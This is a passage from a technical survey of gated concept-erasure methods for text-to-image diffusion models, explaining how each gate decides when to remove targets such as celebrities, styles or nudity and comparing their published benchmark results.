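The router calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and each target concept, then selects the K most similar concepts. The embedding passes through the Mappers for those concepts one after another. This is a hard gate based on rank, with a value of 1 for the K nearest targets and 0 for the others. With 50 Mappers and K set to 3, for example, each prompt passes through three Mappers and skips 47. If a prompt contains more than K targets, at least one of them will not be erased.

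The rule has no minimum similarity, so even a prompt for a bowl of soup passes through K Mappers. If a developer installs only one Mapper, every prompt passes through it, and the module is in effect always on. The Mapper then has to learn from training alone which concepts to change and which to preserve. When Li and colleagues left out the loss term for the common concepts, recognition of objects that the model should have kept fell from 99.5% to 19.5%. With two layers instead of three, too few to learn accurate copying, it fell to 16.3%.

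The results are strong with full training. In the single-object tests, the classifier recognised the target in 0.5% of images and its synonyms in 0.9%, compared with 8.5% and 10.5% for MACE. However, Li and colleagues train each Mapper on ten related terms, such as "kitten" and "siamese" for "cat", so the synonym result may reflect good coverage of a word list more than an ability to handle new wording.

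Routing matters more when there are many targets, because small copying errors would accumulate if every prompt passed through every Mapper. After Li and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, the detector recognised none of them, and it still recognised other celebrities in 90.2% of images, compared with 91.2% for the unedited model. With MACE, the rates were 9.5% for erased celebrities and 81.8% for others.

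After erasing "dog", "truck", "deer" and "Van Gogh", Li and colleagues also tested prompts that combine an object with a style, such as a deer in the style of Monet. MapRoute removed the target objects from every image and kept the others in 98.4%. SPM left the target objects in 61.3% of images and kept the others in 81.0%. MACE removed Van Gogh's style more thoroughly than MapRoute, as measured by CLIP score, but it damaged other styles far more.

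### Gaussian Core LoRA: one gate for a broad concept

SPM and MapRoute both compare the prompt with a concept's name, which works best when the target has a recognisable name. It works less well for a concept like "violence", which covers fist fights, weapons and battlefields, in prompts whose wording varies just as widely. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a concept by the region its prompts occupy in the text encoder's output.

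The gate is fitted to 1,000 prompts that contain the target. The token embeddings of each prompt are averaged, and the averages are compressed to fewer dimensions. A Gaussian mixture model then represents the prompts as several overlapping clusters, called modes. The number of modes, selected by a statistical criterion, was three for hate and five for violence.

The gate measures how far a new prompt z lies from each mode k:

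d_k = Σ_j (z_j − μ_kj)² / σ_kj²

Here μ_k is the centre of the mode, σ_kj² is its variance in dimension j, and the sum runs over all dimensions. Dividing by the variance makes a deviation count for less in directions where target prompts themselves vary a lot. Each mode also has a radius τ_k, set so that about 95% of its training prompts lie within it (90% for hate and harassment). The gate value depends on the smallest ratio r of distance to radius:

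r = min_k (d_k / τ_k), g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − r)/0.2))

The gate value is 0.92 well inside a mode (r = 0.5), 0.5 at the boundary, 0.08 at r = 1.5, and below 0.01 by r = 2. About one in 20 of a mode's training prompts lies outside its radius and receives less than half of the correction unless another mode covers it. Averaging the tokens may cause more missed detections, because a long, harmless description can outweigh a few violent words.

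A second calculation, called routing, determines which correction to apply. It estimates the probability that the prompt belongs to each mode, and these probabilities always add to one. A prompt for a bowl of fruit could get a probability of 0.9 for a mode of violence merely because the other modes are even further away. Gong and colleagues added the distance-based gate because the probabilities alone can't show that a prompt belongs to none of the modes.

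The probabilities feed a small network that produces a matrix C, the "core", which sits between the two LoRA matrices:

ΔW = g·BCA

All prompts share the matrices A and B, while the core varies with the prompt and recombines the adapter's few internal channels. A fixed limit keeps the core close to the identity matrix. If the core were exactly the identity, the result would be an ordinary LoRA adapter. Routing is soft, so a prompt between two modes gets a core suited to a mixture of both.

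To train the adapter, Gong and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each target prompt as a safe version that keeps the rest of the scene. The edited model learns to respond to the original prompt as the unedited model responds to the safe version, and to keep its response to the safe version unchanged. The second requirement matters because the safe version may resemble the original closely enough to open the gate.

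The mathematical argument for routing assumes that each prompt has an ideal core and that the loss grows with the squared distance from it. The best core for a fixed adapter is then the average of the ideal cores, and the remaining error is their variance around that average. Routing reduces this error to the extent that the ideal cores differ between modes. Gong and colleagues checked this by comparing the weight changes indicated by individual prompts during training. For violence, the cosine similarity of these changes averaged 0.21 within a mode and 0.06 across modes. Both values are low, so the modes capture only part of the variation.

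Gong and colleagues tested their method on seven categories of unsafe content from I2P, with 400 images per category. The Q16 classifier flagged an average of 4.6% of the method's images as unsafe, compared with 33.1% for the unedited model, 6.1% for MACE and 5.0% for the strongest competitor, which also divides a concept into prototypes. The lead over this competitor is about 11 images out of 2,800, which is too small to mean much. The new method has a clearer advantage in specificity, with an FID of 22.6 on ordinary COCO captions, compared with 26.5 for the competitor and 38.5 for MACE.

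The choice of radius involves a trade-off, which Gong and colleagues measured for violence:

| Training prompts within the radius (%) | Images judged unsafe (%) | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.8 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95 | 5.5 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5 | 5.3 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 24.1 | 25.3 |

Going from 90 to 95% noticeably improves erasure. Beyond that, widening the radius barely helps, while the images match ordinary captions less and less well, which suggests that the gate is opening for harmless prompts. A few unusual training prompts can make the region much larger than necessary.

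Most of the improvement in erasure seems to come from routing. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, 15.3% of the images generated from violence prompts were unsafe, compared with 9.5% for a version that assigns each prompt to a single mode and 5.5% for the full method. Gong and colleagues also used this design to erase 50 celebrities with one adapter that has 30 modes.

### A sparse autoencoder as the gate

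In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) place both the gate and the correction inside the text encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable. Here the autoencoder processes each token's embedding.

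To erase a concept, Tian and colleagues list the features that its tokens activate most strongly. They then remove from this list any feature that is also among the strongest for a concept they want to keep. For example, "Bill Clinton" activates features for "Bill" and for "Clinton". If Bill Murray is a concept to keep, they remove the features that the two men share, leaving only those specific to Clinton. The module scales these down and reconstructs the embedding from the result. Adding another target requires another list of features but no further training.

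Even without any erasure, the reconstruction would be slightly inaccurate and would alter every image a little. A hard gate prevents this. It measures the squared difference between the original embedding e and its reconstruction ê:

g = 1 if ‖e − ê‖² < threshold, otherwise 0

The module passes on the reconstruction if the gate is open and the original embedding if it is closed. When the gate is closed, the prompt therefore has exactly the same effect as it would without the module. SPM's soft gate doesn't guarantee this, because it applies some of the correction whenever the similarity is above zero.

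Why a small error should indicate the target is unclear. Suppressing a concept's features ought to make its reconstruction worse, and the autoencoder's training data also included celebrities and captions that the model should keep. Tian and colleagues support the rule with a histogram in which the errors for 50 target celebrities are clearly separate from those for other celebrities, artistic styles and COCO captions. The histogram shows that the rule worked for those concepts but gives little reason to expect the same separation for others.

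The most informative test therefore uses 10,000 of real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, which were not in the autoencoder's training data for the celebrity test. After 50 celebrities were erased, the FID for these prompts was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for CPE and 11.10 for MACE. The detector recognised none of the erased celebrities. The gate so changed very little for ordinary users, although an FID above zero suggests that it still opened for some of their prompts.

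For nudity, Tian and colleagues counted 18 exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts with their method, compared with 40 for CPE and 111 for MACE. Ten of the 18 were male genitalia, more than the seven the unedited model produced. An automated attack that searches for prompts to restore the erased content succeeded in 12.6% of cases against their method, compared with 66.9% against MACE.

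### What a decision before denoising misses

A gate that uses only the prompt has to predict what the model will generate. Starting noise also affects the image, so the same prompt can produce the target in one image and not in another, but the gate assigns both the same value.

Lyu and colleagues describe a false trigger that reading the prompt better could not prevent. They asked for a picture of Mickey, but the unedited model failed to draw him. The name still opened the gate, and SPM altered an image that contained nothing to erase. The opposite error, a missed trigger, is more serious for safety. The model may add nudity when the prompt gives no hint of it, and a gate that reads only the prompt can't open when the nudity starts to appear in the image.

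A gate that sets a single value for the whole prompt can't protect the rest of the picture. If SPM's gate opens for Snoopy, the correction also acts on a dog sitting next to him, much as attributes leak between objects.

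## How does a gate that reads the model's internal features work?

A gate built into the U-Net can make finer distinctions than one that sets a single value for the whole prompt. CPE gives each prompt token its own gate value, GLoCE gives one to each position in the unfinished image, and GRACE sets a new one for each layer at each denoising step. All three keep the original weights frozen and add small modules next to them.

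### CPE: one gate value per token

CPE's gate sits beside the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. It reads the token embeddings as they enter these layers, so its output still depends on the prompt and not the image, but it evaluates each token in context. Lee and colleagues designed it this way to handle words that different concepts share, such as "Bill" in Bill Clinton and Bill Murray.

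The calculation for a token with embedding e_i has three steps:

1. The gate compares the token with every token in the prompt and turns the results into weights a_ij that sum to one. This is a small attention calculation with its own pair of thin matrices.
2. It uses these weights to mix the embeddings: ẽ_i = Σ_j a_ij e_j.
3. It scores the mixture against a learned vector v and passes the score through a sigmoid: g_i = sigmoid(vᵀẽ_i).

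The module then adds g_i·BAẽ_i to the token's key, and a correction of the same form to its value.

The score of a mixture is the weighted average of its tokens' scores, so a token's score depends on its context. Suppose that v gives "Clinton" a score of 8, "Murray" −8 and "Bill" 0, and that the mixture for "Bill" has 60% of its weight on the surname next to it. The score for "Bill" is then 4.8 in "Bill Clinton", which gives a gate value of 0.99, and −4.8 in "Bill Murray", which gives a gate value of 0.01.

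All cross-attention layers share the same gate, because whether the prompt names the target doesn't depend on the layer. Only the matrices A and B differ between layers. Erasing one concept therefore adds less than 0.01% to the model's parameters. Each token's embedding stays the same at every denoising step, so its gate value does too.

Training needs only text because both loss terms apply to the keys and values, not the finished image. The erasing term moves the target's keys and values slightly past the surrogate's, by 30% of the distance between the two for celebrities. The second term, attention anchoring, penalises any correction to a few similar concepts that the model should keep. Lee and colleagues have a language model list many candidates and select the ones closest to the target. They then add noise to these anchors and blend pairs of them so that the module doesn't learn to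 protect only those few names. SPM's anchoring loss instead samples mostly distant concepts.

Attention anchoring penalises the size of the correction rather than the gate value, so the correction to a protected concept can be small either because the gate closes or because BAẽ_i is small. Lee and colleagues also train each module against adversarial embeddings that bring the target concept back.

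Each target has its own module. When developers install several, each token receives only the correction from the module with the highest gate value. If Bill Clinton and Elon Musk are both targets and appear in the same prompt, "Clinton" gets the Clinton module's correction and "Musk" gets the Musk module's. In SPM, by contrast, corrections from several modules add up. The drawback of choosing the highest value is that an extra module can raise the maximum but never lower it, so false triggers on harmless tokens become more likely as the number of targets grows.

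In their main test, Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then measured how much the images of 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 64 characters such as Minnie Mouse changed, using KID (Kernel Inception Distance), an alternative to FID that is more reliable for small sets of images. A lower KID means the images changed less, which is better here.

| Model | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | Styles, KID × 100 | Characters, KID × 100 |
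|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.35 | 90.86 | – | – |
| ESD-x | 7.30 | 10.39 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
| ESD-u | 21.20 | 28.16 | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| UCE | 0.09 | 34.42 | 5.59 | 3.31 |
| MACE | 3.29 | 84.64 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| CPE | 0.37 | 88.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

UCE erased slightly more than CPE but lost most of the other celebrities. MACE did well on the other celebrities, which its edit protected, but changed styles and characters far more than CPE did.

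CPE also performed well with 100 artistic styles as targets. The CLIP score for the erased styles fell from 29.63 to 20.67, compared with 22.59 for MACE, 21.31 for UCE and 19.66 for ESD-u. For 100 other styles that should have been kept, CPE scored 28.95, nearly the same as the unedited model's 28.96. ESD-u scored 19.55 on these styles, about the same as on its targets, so it had erased both sets about equally.

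The gate can be very small. Even with rank-one matrices in the attention calculation, the detector recognised only 0.74% of the erased celebrities, compared with 87.63% of the others. Rank 16, the setting in the table, is slightly better, and higher ranks bring almost no further improvement. Nudity, a much broader concept, needed a larger module, with rank 64 for the gate and rank 4 for the correction.

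### GLoCE: replacing features at individual image positions

CPE decides which words to correct, but it has no direct control over where in the image the correction takes effect. Lee, Lim and Chun, in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which appeared at CVPR in 2025, move the gate from the text to the image. Their module, GLoCE, follows layers of the U-Net. Each layer's output holds one feature vector x for every position in the unfinished image, with 640 numbers per vector in one of the later layers. GLoCE processes each position separately:

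f(x) = (1 − g(x))·x + g(x)·(Px + b)

When g = 0, the feature passes through unchanged, and when g = 1, the module replaces it with Px + b. In a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried, the gate should open at the positions that make up Musk's face and stay closed elsewhere.

GLoCE requires no training. Lee and colleagues generate a few images of the target and of a surrogate, such as "a person", and record the model's features. Even a few images provide thousands of feature vectors, because each layer produces one per position at every denoising step. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. In a check with 32 images per concept, a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation, so GLoCE can describe a concept with only those. For celebrities, it keeps 16 directions for the target and two for the surrogate.

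With these directions as the columns of V_t and V_s, and with μ_t and μ_s as the average features of the target and surrogate, the replacement is:

Px + b = η[μ_s + V_s V_sᵀ(I − V_t V_tᵀ)(x − μ_t)]

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Subtract the target's average feature.
2. Remove whatever lies in the target's 16 main directions.
3. Of the remainder, keep only what lies in the surrogate's two main directions.
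4. Add the surrogate's average feature.

The factor η scales the result. It is 1 for celebrities and 5 for nudity.

This is the exact solution to a constrained least-squares problem. The replacement features must be uncorrelated with the target's main directions and, within that constraint, as close as possible to the original features projected onto the surrogate's directions. The constraint comes from LEACE, an earlier erasure method that worked well on language tasks but needs a full matrix for every layer.

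Much of the replacement is the surrogate's average feature, since only two directions of the original variation remain. When Lee and colleagues left out this average, b, recognition of 50 erased celebrities rose from 1.17% to 6.67%, a larger rise than when they left out either set of directions.

### How GLoCE fits its gate

The gate measures how far a feature lies from a reference point β along a few directions V:

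g(x) = sigmoid(α(‖Vᵀ(x − β)‖² − γ))

All four parameters come from generated images. The reference point β is the average feature of a general concept such as "a celebrity". Subtracting it removes much of what the target, George Clooney, shares with Morgan Freeman, whom the model should still be able to generate. V holds the main directions of the target's features after this subtraction. The experiments use one direction, so the gate depends on a single number per position. Squaring that number discards its sign, so a feature equally far from β in the opposite direction also opens the gate.

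The threshold γ depends on anchor concepts, similar concepts that the model should keep. For each set of anchor features, Lee and colleagues take the highest score at any position, because one high-scoring position is enough to cause a false trigger. They set γ to the mean of these maxima plus τ times their variance. At the standard setting of τ = 2.5, the steepness α is so high that the gate value goes from 0.01 to 0.99 as the score rises from 0.0025 below the threshold to 0.0025 above it, which in practice is close to a hard gate.

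Raising τ makes the gate harder to open. Lee and colleagues measured the effect with 50 erased celebrities, using prompts that name one erased celebrity and one other:

| τ | Erased celebrity recognised (%) | Other celebrity recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 80.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.67 | 85.83 |
| 2.5 | 1.17 | 95.17 |
| 5.0 | 6.50 | 97.83 |

Up to 2.5, a higher threshold protects the second person at no cost to erasure. At 5.0 the gate starts to miss targets.

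These two-person prompts are the most informative test of GLoCE, because they show whether an edit stays in its own part of the image. Lee and colleagues kept only prompts for which the celebrity detector was at least 99% confident before erasure, and they ran the same prompts on the always-on methods:

| Method | Musk erased: Musk (%) | Musk erased: other person (%) | 50 erased: target (%) | 50 erased: other person (%) |
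|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 26.67 | 57.33 | 17.17 | 13.17 |
| ESD-u | 0.67 | 39.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 2.00 | 56.67 | 0.00 | 20.67 |
| MACE | 0.00 | 70.67 | 9.50 | 81.83 |
| GLoCE | 0.67 | 95.33 | 1.17 | 95.17 |

Even with a single target, the always-on methods lost the second person in 29 to 61% of images, while GLoCE lost them in about 5%. The comparison doesn't include CPE, so it can't show whether a gate value per token would have protected the second person as well.

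GLoCE and CPE perform almost equally when the prompt includes only one person. After GLoCE erased the same 50 celebrities, the detector recognised 0.95% of them and 88.38% of the others. Locating the target therefore helps mainly when the target shares the image with something else.

For nudity, GLoCE reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 743 to 8, while CPE left 40 and MACE left 111. Part of GLoCE's lead over CPE may come from the choice of keywords, since Lee and colleagues erased 12 with GLoCE and four with CPE. GLoCE's CLIP score on ordinary captions was slightly lower, at 30.95 compared with 31.19 for CPE and 31.34 for the unedited model.

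### GRACE: how much of a feature points towards the target

GLoCE needs images of similar concepts to set its threshold, while *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind Gaussian Core LoRA) derives its threshold largely from geometry. GRACE's gate measures what share of a feature's length lies in a sensitive subspace, a small set of directions associated with the target.

To find these directions, the method runs 500 prompts about the target through the unedited model and records features at selected layers. It weights each prompt in proportion to its CLIP similarity to the target's name. Principal component analysis then keeps just enough directions to explain 99% of the weighted variation. For the singer Ariana Grande, this took 6 to 12 directions in each of seven layers, whose features have 640 or 1,280 dimensions.

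During generation, the gate averages a layer's features over all image positions to get one vector h. With the K sensitive directions as the columns of V, it calculates:

E = ‖Vᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

g = sigmoid(40(E − √(K/C) − 0.03))

C is the number of dimensions of h. E is 0 if the feature has no component in the sensitive subspace and 1 if it lies entirely within that subspace.

The term √(K/C) is the value of E to expect from a random feature. If the C components of h are independent and equally variable, each direction accounts for an average of 1/C of the squared length, so K directions account for K/C. The square root converts this from squared length to length. With K = 10 and C = 640, the result is √(1/64) = 0.125. A feature unrelated to the target would therefore have an E of about 0.125, and only values clearly above that are evidence of the target.

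The margin of 0.03 raises the threshold in this example to 0.155. The gate value is 0.86 at E = 0.20 and 0.98 at E = 0.25. But it is still 0.23 at the random average of 0.125, so an unrelated feature at that level receives almost a quarter of the correction. Random features vary around this average, and under the same assumptions about 12% of them would exceed the threshold and open the gate more than halfway.

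Real features aren't random in this sense, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. Features in neural networks usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and harmless images may well share the directions in which images of the target vary most. Two pictures of singers on stage, for example, have much in common apart from the singer's identity. GLoCE subtracts the average celebrity to reduce this problem, but GRACE doesn't compare the target with other concepts when it finds the subspace. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a small subspace is not necessarily specific to the target.

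A second factor controls timing. It depends on the denoising step t, which counts down from 50 as the image takes shape:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − t_start))

The module multiplies its correction by both s(t) and g. If t_start is 40, s(t) is below 0.01 at step 45, 0.5 at step 40 and above 0.99 at step 35. It rises from 0.05 to 0.95 in about six steps. Starting earlier erases the target more completely but changes neighbouring concepts and the overall image more, so Gong and colleagues choose t_start separately for each concept.

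A small two-layer network computes the correction separately at each image position. But the gate has a single value for the whole layer, so GRACE, unlike GLoCE, can't close its gate over just one part of the picture. Averaging over positions may also hide a target that occupies only a small area.

Gong and colleagues train the network without a surrogate concept. They take the CLIP embedding of a prompt and subtract its component along the target's embedding, which leaves a description of everything else in the prompt. The edited model learns to produce images that match this remainder. A second loss term penalises changes outside the sensitive subspace, so the same directions guide both the correction and the gate.

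With several targets, GRACE combines the corrections and reduces those for targets whose subspaces overlap. If two targets are equally active and have identical subspaces, each correction gets half weight. CPE would keep only one of the two corrections.

Gong and colleagues tested GRACE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with cartoon characters. The table covers two edits, one that erased only Snoopy and one that erased Snoopy, Winnie the Pooh and Hello Kitty. The CLIP score is the average of the three erased characters' individual scores, and lower means better erasure. The FID measures how much images of Pikachu changed.

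| Method | CLIP score, three erased | Pikachu FID, one erased | Pikachu FID, three erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 21.74 | 26.52 | 45.42 |
| MACE | 18.39 | 91.78 | 120.84 |
| SPEED | 19.11 | 21.43 | 29.67 |
| SPM (gated) | 18.78 | 32.37 | 44.32 |
| GRACE | 18.53 | 19.74 | 23.68 |

GRACE erased the three characters about as thoroughly as MACE and changed Pikachu much less. Its advantage over SPEED, the always-on edit designed to leave protected concepts unchanged, was far smaller. When erasing Van Gogh's style, GRACE also changed images in Monet's style the least, with an FID of 30.71, compared with 35.03 for SPEED, 94.43 for ESD and 98.37 for MACE.

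The results are less impressive with many targets:

| Celebrities erased | GRACE: erased / others recognised (%) | SPEED: erased / others recognised (%) | MACE: erased / others recognised (%) | GRACE: CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 / 88.71 | 1.83 / 87.84 | 1.58 / 86.35 | 25.78 |
| 20 | 2.16 / 86.94 | 2.51 / 85.63 | 1.97 / 83.76 | 24.11 |
| 50 | 3.29 / 83.02 | 4.26 / 81.16 | 3.11 / 78.57 | 22.86 |

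With 50 targets, GRACE's rate on other celebrities fell about seven percentage points from the unedited model's 90.12%. GLoCE and CPE lost less than three points in their own tests with 50 targets. GRACE's CLIP score on ordinary captions also dropped steadily from the unedited model's 26.73 as more gates were installed. If the gates had stayed closed for these captions, adding more should have made little difference. The decline would be expected if each gate applies a fraction of its correction to unrelated prompts and these fractions accumulate.

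SPEED kept 88.48% of other celebrities in its developers' own test with 50 targets, compared with 81.16% here. The gap between GRACE and a well-tuned always-on edit could therefore be smaller than it appears here, or even reversed.

### The neighbour gap

A gate that can locate the target in an image may still confuse it with something very similar. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* makes this criticism of GLoCE. After GLoCE erases one breed of dog, the model also draws other breeds less accurately, even when the picture contains no other dog. The paper calls this the "neighbor gap" and proposes a method, NLCE, to close it.

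NLCE also needs no training and works in three stages. The first stage finds neighbours of the target by picking the Wikipedia titles with the most similar embeddings, dropping abstract and obscure terms, and ranking the rest by visual similarity. For the Bluetick, a hunting dog, the list includes the beagle and the basset hound, but also Huckleberry Hound, a cartoon dog, so the selection isn't perfect.

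The first stage then edits the key and value matrices with this operator:

I − βP_target + γP_neighbours P_target

Here P_target picks out the part of a vector that lies in the target's main directions, and P_neighbours does the same for the neighbours. The second term removes the target's part, and the third adds back whatever portion of it also lies in the neighbours' main directions. For a single target, this edit applies to every prompt. With several targets, NLCE matches words and embeddings to find which ones are in the prompt, and applies the edit only for those.

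The second stage, the spatial gate, runs the U-Net twice at each denoising step. The first pass only records attention maps. NLCE selects the tokens whose embeddings still have a large component in the target's directions and adds up the attention they receive at each image position to get that position's gate value, G. In the second pass, NLCE multiplies the attention to these tokens by 1 − G. Their share of the attention drops to 24% where it was 60% but barely changes where it was 5%, so the surroundings stay almost the same.

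The last stage is a hard gate. Wherever G exceeds a threshold, NLCE sets the U-Net's features to zero, to remove any remaining trace of the target.

The tests use dog breeds and flower types that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw reliably, with 25 images per class. The following results are for erasing ten classes at once:

| Method | Erased breeds recognised (%) | Other breeds recognised (%) | Erased flowers recognised (%) | Other flowers recognised (%) |
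|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 24.8 | 35.6 | 23.6 | 34.5 |
| UCE | 3.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GLoCE | 78.0 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| NLCE | 26.8 | 91.9 | 24.4 | 91.8 |

The always-on methods lost most of the other classes, and after MACE's edit the model could draw hardly any dogs or flowers correctly. NLCE had the best balance between removing the targets and keeping the other classes, although it still left about a quarter of the targets recognisable.

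GLoCE's row shows a different problem from the one the criticism describes, because recognition fell by about the same amount for erased and retained classes. The method seems to have barely distinguished between them. In the single-target tests, erasure varied widely, with the Bluetick still recognisable in 28% of images and the camellia in 92%. Recognition of the other classes fell to between 74 and 79% in all four cases. These figures show damage to neighbours, but they also show that GLoCE often failed to erase the target. One possible reason is that the comparison used GLoCE's standard settings, which its developers may not have tuned for breeds or flowers.

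NLCE also harmed neighbours in the single-target tests, where recognition of the other classes fell to 76–84%. It did better with ten targets than with one, which makes the two sets of results hard to reconcile.

NLCE and GLoCE perform about equally well on celebrities. On the two-person prompts from GLoCE's evaluation, NLCE kept the second person in 93 to 97% of images and GLoCE in about 95%, and both removed the target almost completely.

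It is unclear how much the neighbour term contributes. With ten dog breeds erased, recognition of the other breeds was 91.9% whether the term's weight γ was 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. With celebrities, however, recognition of the second person was about 94% at γ = 1.0, but about 90% at 0.8 and 86% at 1.2, so restoring too much of the neighbours' directions can do as much harm as restoring too little.

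## How can a target concept be detected in the image while it is being generated?

A prompt is often a poor guide to what the image will contain. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the I2P prompts. An automatic text checker rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time. Even the words "japanese body" led to explicit nudity in more than 75% of images.

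Several methods detect the concept during denoising, using the noise estimates, the attention maps or a preview of the finished image. Their gates control an extra term in the sampling or attention calculation, and none of the methods adds a LoRA adapter.

### Safe Latent Diffusion: comparing noise estimates

To the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third for an unsafe description S, a list of 20 terms that includes "hate", "nudity", "weapons" and "cruelty". It then subtracts a safety term inside the guidance formula:

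ε_safe = ε(z, ∅) + α[ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − μ·(ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅))]

The difference ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅) is the direction in which the unsafe description would move the image, so subtracting it moves the image the other way. The factor μ is the gate. It has a separate value for each number in the latent:

μ = min(1, s·|ε(z, c) − ε(z, S)|) where ε(z, c) − ε(z, S) < λ, and 0 elsewhere

Here λ is a threshold and s sets the strength. (The published equation has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying text describes clipping at 1.) Since s is at least 200 in the recommended settings, the gate works almost like a switch. At s = 1,000, a difference of 0.001 is enough to bring μ to 1.

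Schramowski and colleagues intend the condition to select the parts of the latent where the prompt leads towards unsafe content. The formula does this only roughly, because it compares signed numbers. With λ = 0, the gate opens wherever the prompt's prediction is lower than the unsafe one. If the prompt is unrelated to S and the difference between the predictions is equally likely to be positive or negative, the gate opens for about half of the latent. Where the two predictions match exactly, μ is zero, although a match should be the clearest sign of unsafe content.

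Two further parameters control timing. SLD doesn't apply the safety term during a warm-up period, so that the overall composition can form undisturbed. A momentum term keeps a running average of the safety term, including during warm-up, and adds part of it to later corrections. Images that were heading towards unsafe content from the start therefore get a stronger correction once the guidance begins.

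Schramowski and colleagues suggest four settings and tested them on I2P. The last column gives the FID for ordinary COCO captions, measured against real photographs:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | s | λ | Images judged inappropriate (%) | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | – | 39 | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13 | 18.28 |
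| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9 | 18.76 |

SLD's best safety result comes from the setting with the least gating. At λ = 1, nearly every part of the latent meets the condition, and without warm-up the safety term acts from the first step, so SLD is effectively always on. Schramowski and colleagues note that this setting often behaves like a negative prompt, a standard technique that replaces the empty prompt with a description of what to avoid. A negative prompt alone left 18% of images inappropriate, compared with 9% at SLD's maximum setting. Most of that 9% may be false alarms, since the classifier wrongly flags harmless images at about the same rate.

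The FID also rises at every setting, even though COCO captions describe everyday scenes, as one would expect if the gate stays partly open for harmless prompts. In a user study, however, about 63% of users rated SLD's images as equal to or better than the originals in quality, regardless of the setting.

### Detect-and-Guide: finding the region first

SLD does not explicitly map where the unsafe content is in the image. *Detect-and-Guide* (DAG; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first locates the target concept and then applies similar guidance only there. At every denoising step, the model's cross-attention layers already compute a query for each image position. DAG compares these queries with keys from a separate text embedding that describes nudity. The resulting attention map shows where nudity is forming, even if the user's prompt never mentions it.

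The plain embedding of "nude person" doesn't detect nudity well, because its attention map spreads into the background and in one example highlights a cat. Li and colleagues therefore leave the U-Net unchanged and train the embedding on eight generated images, five with nudity and three without. A segmentation tool outlines the exposed parts of the body in the first five, leaving out faces and hair. The other three get an empty outline, so that the embedding learns not to respond to things like dogs and cats. The training data include the U-Net's features from all 50 denoising steps, so the embedding also learns to detect nudity in very noisy latents.

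DAG counts a position as unsafe if its attention value is above 0.5. Two factors then set the strength of the correction. One grows with the attention value at each position. The other is five times the unsafe share of the image, so it is 1 when a fifth of the image is unsafe and 2.5 when half is.

The area factor also limits the harm from false triggers. In training, Li and colleagues rescale each map so that its highest value is 1. If DAG does the same during generation, at least one position will exceed 0.5 in every image, including harmless ones. They report a few values above 0.5 in the map for "a nude wall". A region that covers 1% of the picture gets a factor of only 0.05, so it has little effect.

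Li and colleagues tested DAG only on sexual content. They claim that it balances removing nudity with following the rest of the prompt better than earlier methods do. DAG would be harder to apply to a concept without a clear outline, such as an artist's style, because the segmentation tool would have no region to mark.

### One trigger, several corrections

SLD uses the same unsafe description to detect a problem and to correct it. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that one broad description is too coarse for the correction. Blood and weapons, for example, both count as violence but look nothing alike. Steering away from their average is too imprecise to remove either reliably, and stronger steering damages harmless parts of the picture.

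The trigger uses a single broad description, because detecting that the image is heading towards some kind of violence is enough to open the gate. The correction, however, has to distinguish a knife from a pool of blood, because each needs a different replacement.

Their method, EBSG, computes the trigger from two directions at each denoising step:

d_c = ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅), d_h = ε(z, h) − ε(z, ∅)

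The gate compares the direction in which the prompt moves the image with the direction in which the harmful concept h would move it, where h is the average embedding of a few keywords such as "nudity" and "naked body". It opens when the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 for nudity and 0.35 for violence, and stays open until the image is finished. Unlike SLD's comparison of individual numbers, this test produces one result for the whole image, so until the threshold is exceeded, generation proceeds exactly as it would without the module.

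For the correction, Kil and colleagues divide each concept into families. Those for sexual content are naked bodies, sexual acts, exposed body parts and suggestive poses. Each family has harmful keywords, a few example images and safe counterparts, such as "clothed body" for "naked body". EBSG computes one attention map per family from the keywords and another from the example images, and assigns each image position to the family with the highest value. It then adds this term to the noise estimate:

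s·Σ_f M_f·(d_safe,f − d_harm,f)

The sum runs over the families f. M_f is the family's mask, d_harm,f and d_safe,f are the directions of its harmful and safe keywords, and s is the strength. The correction moves each family's masked region away from its harmful keywords and towards its safe ones.

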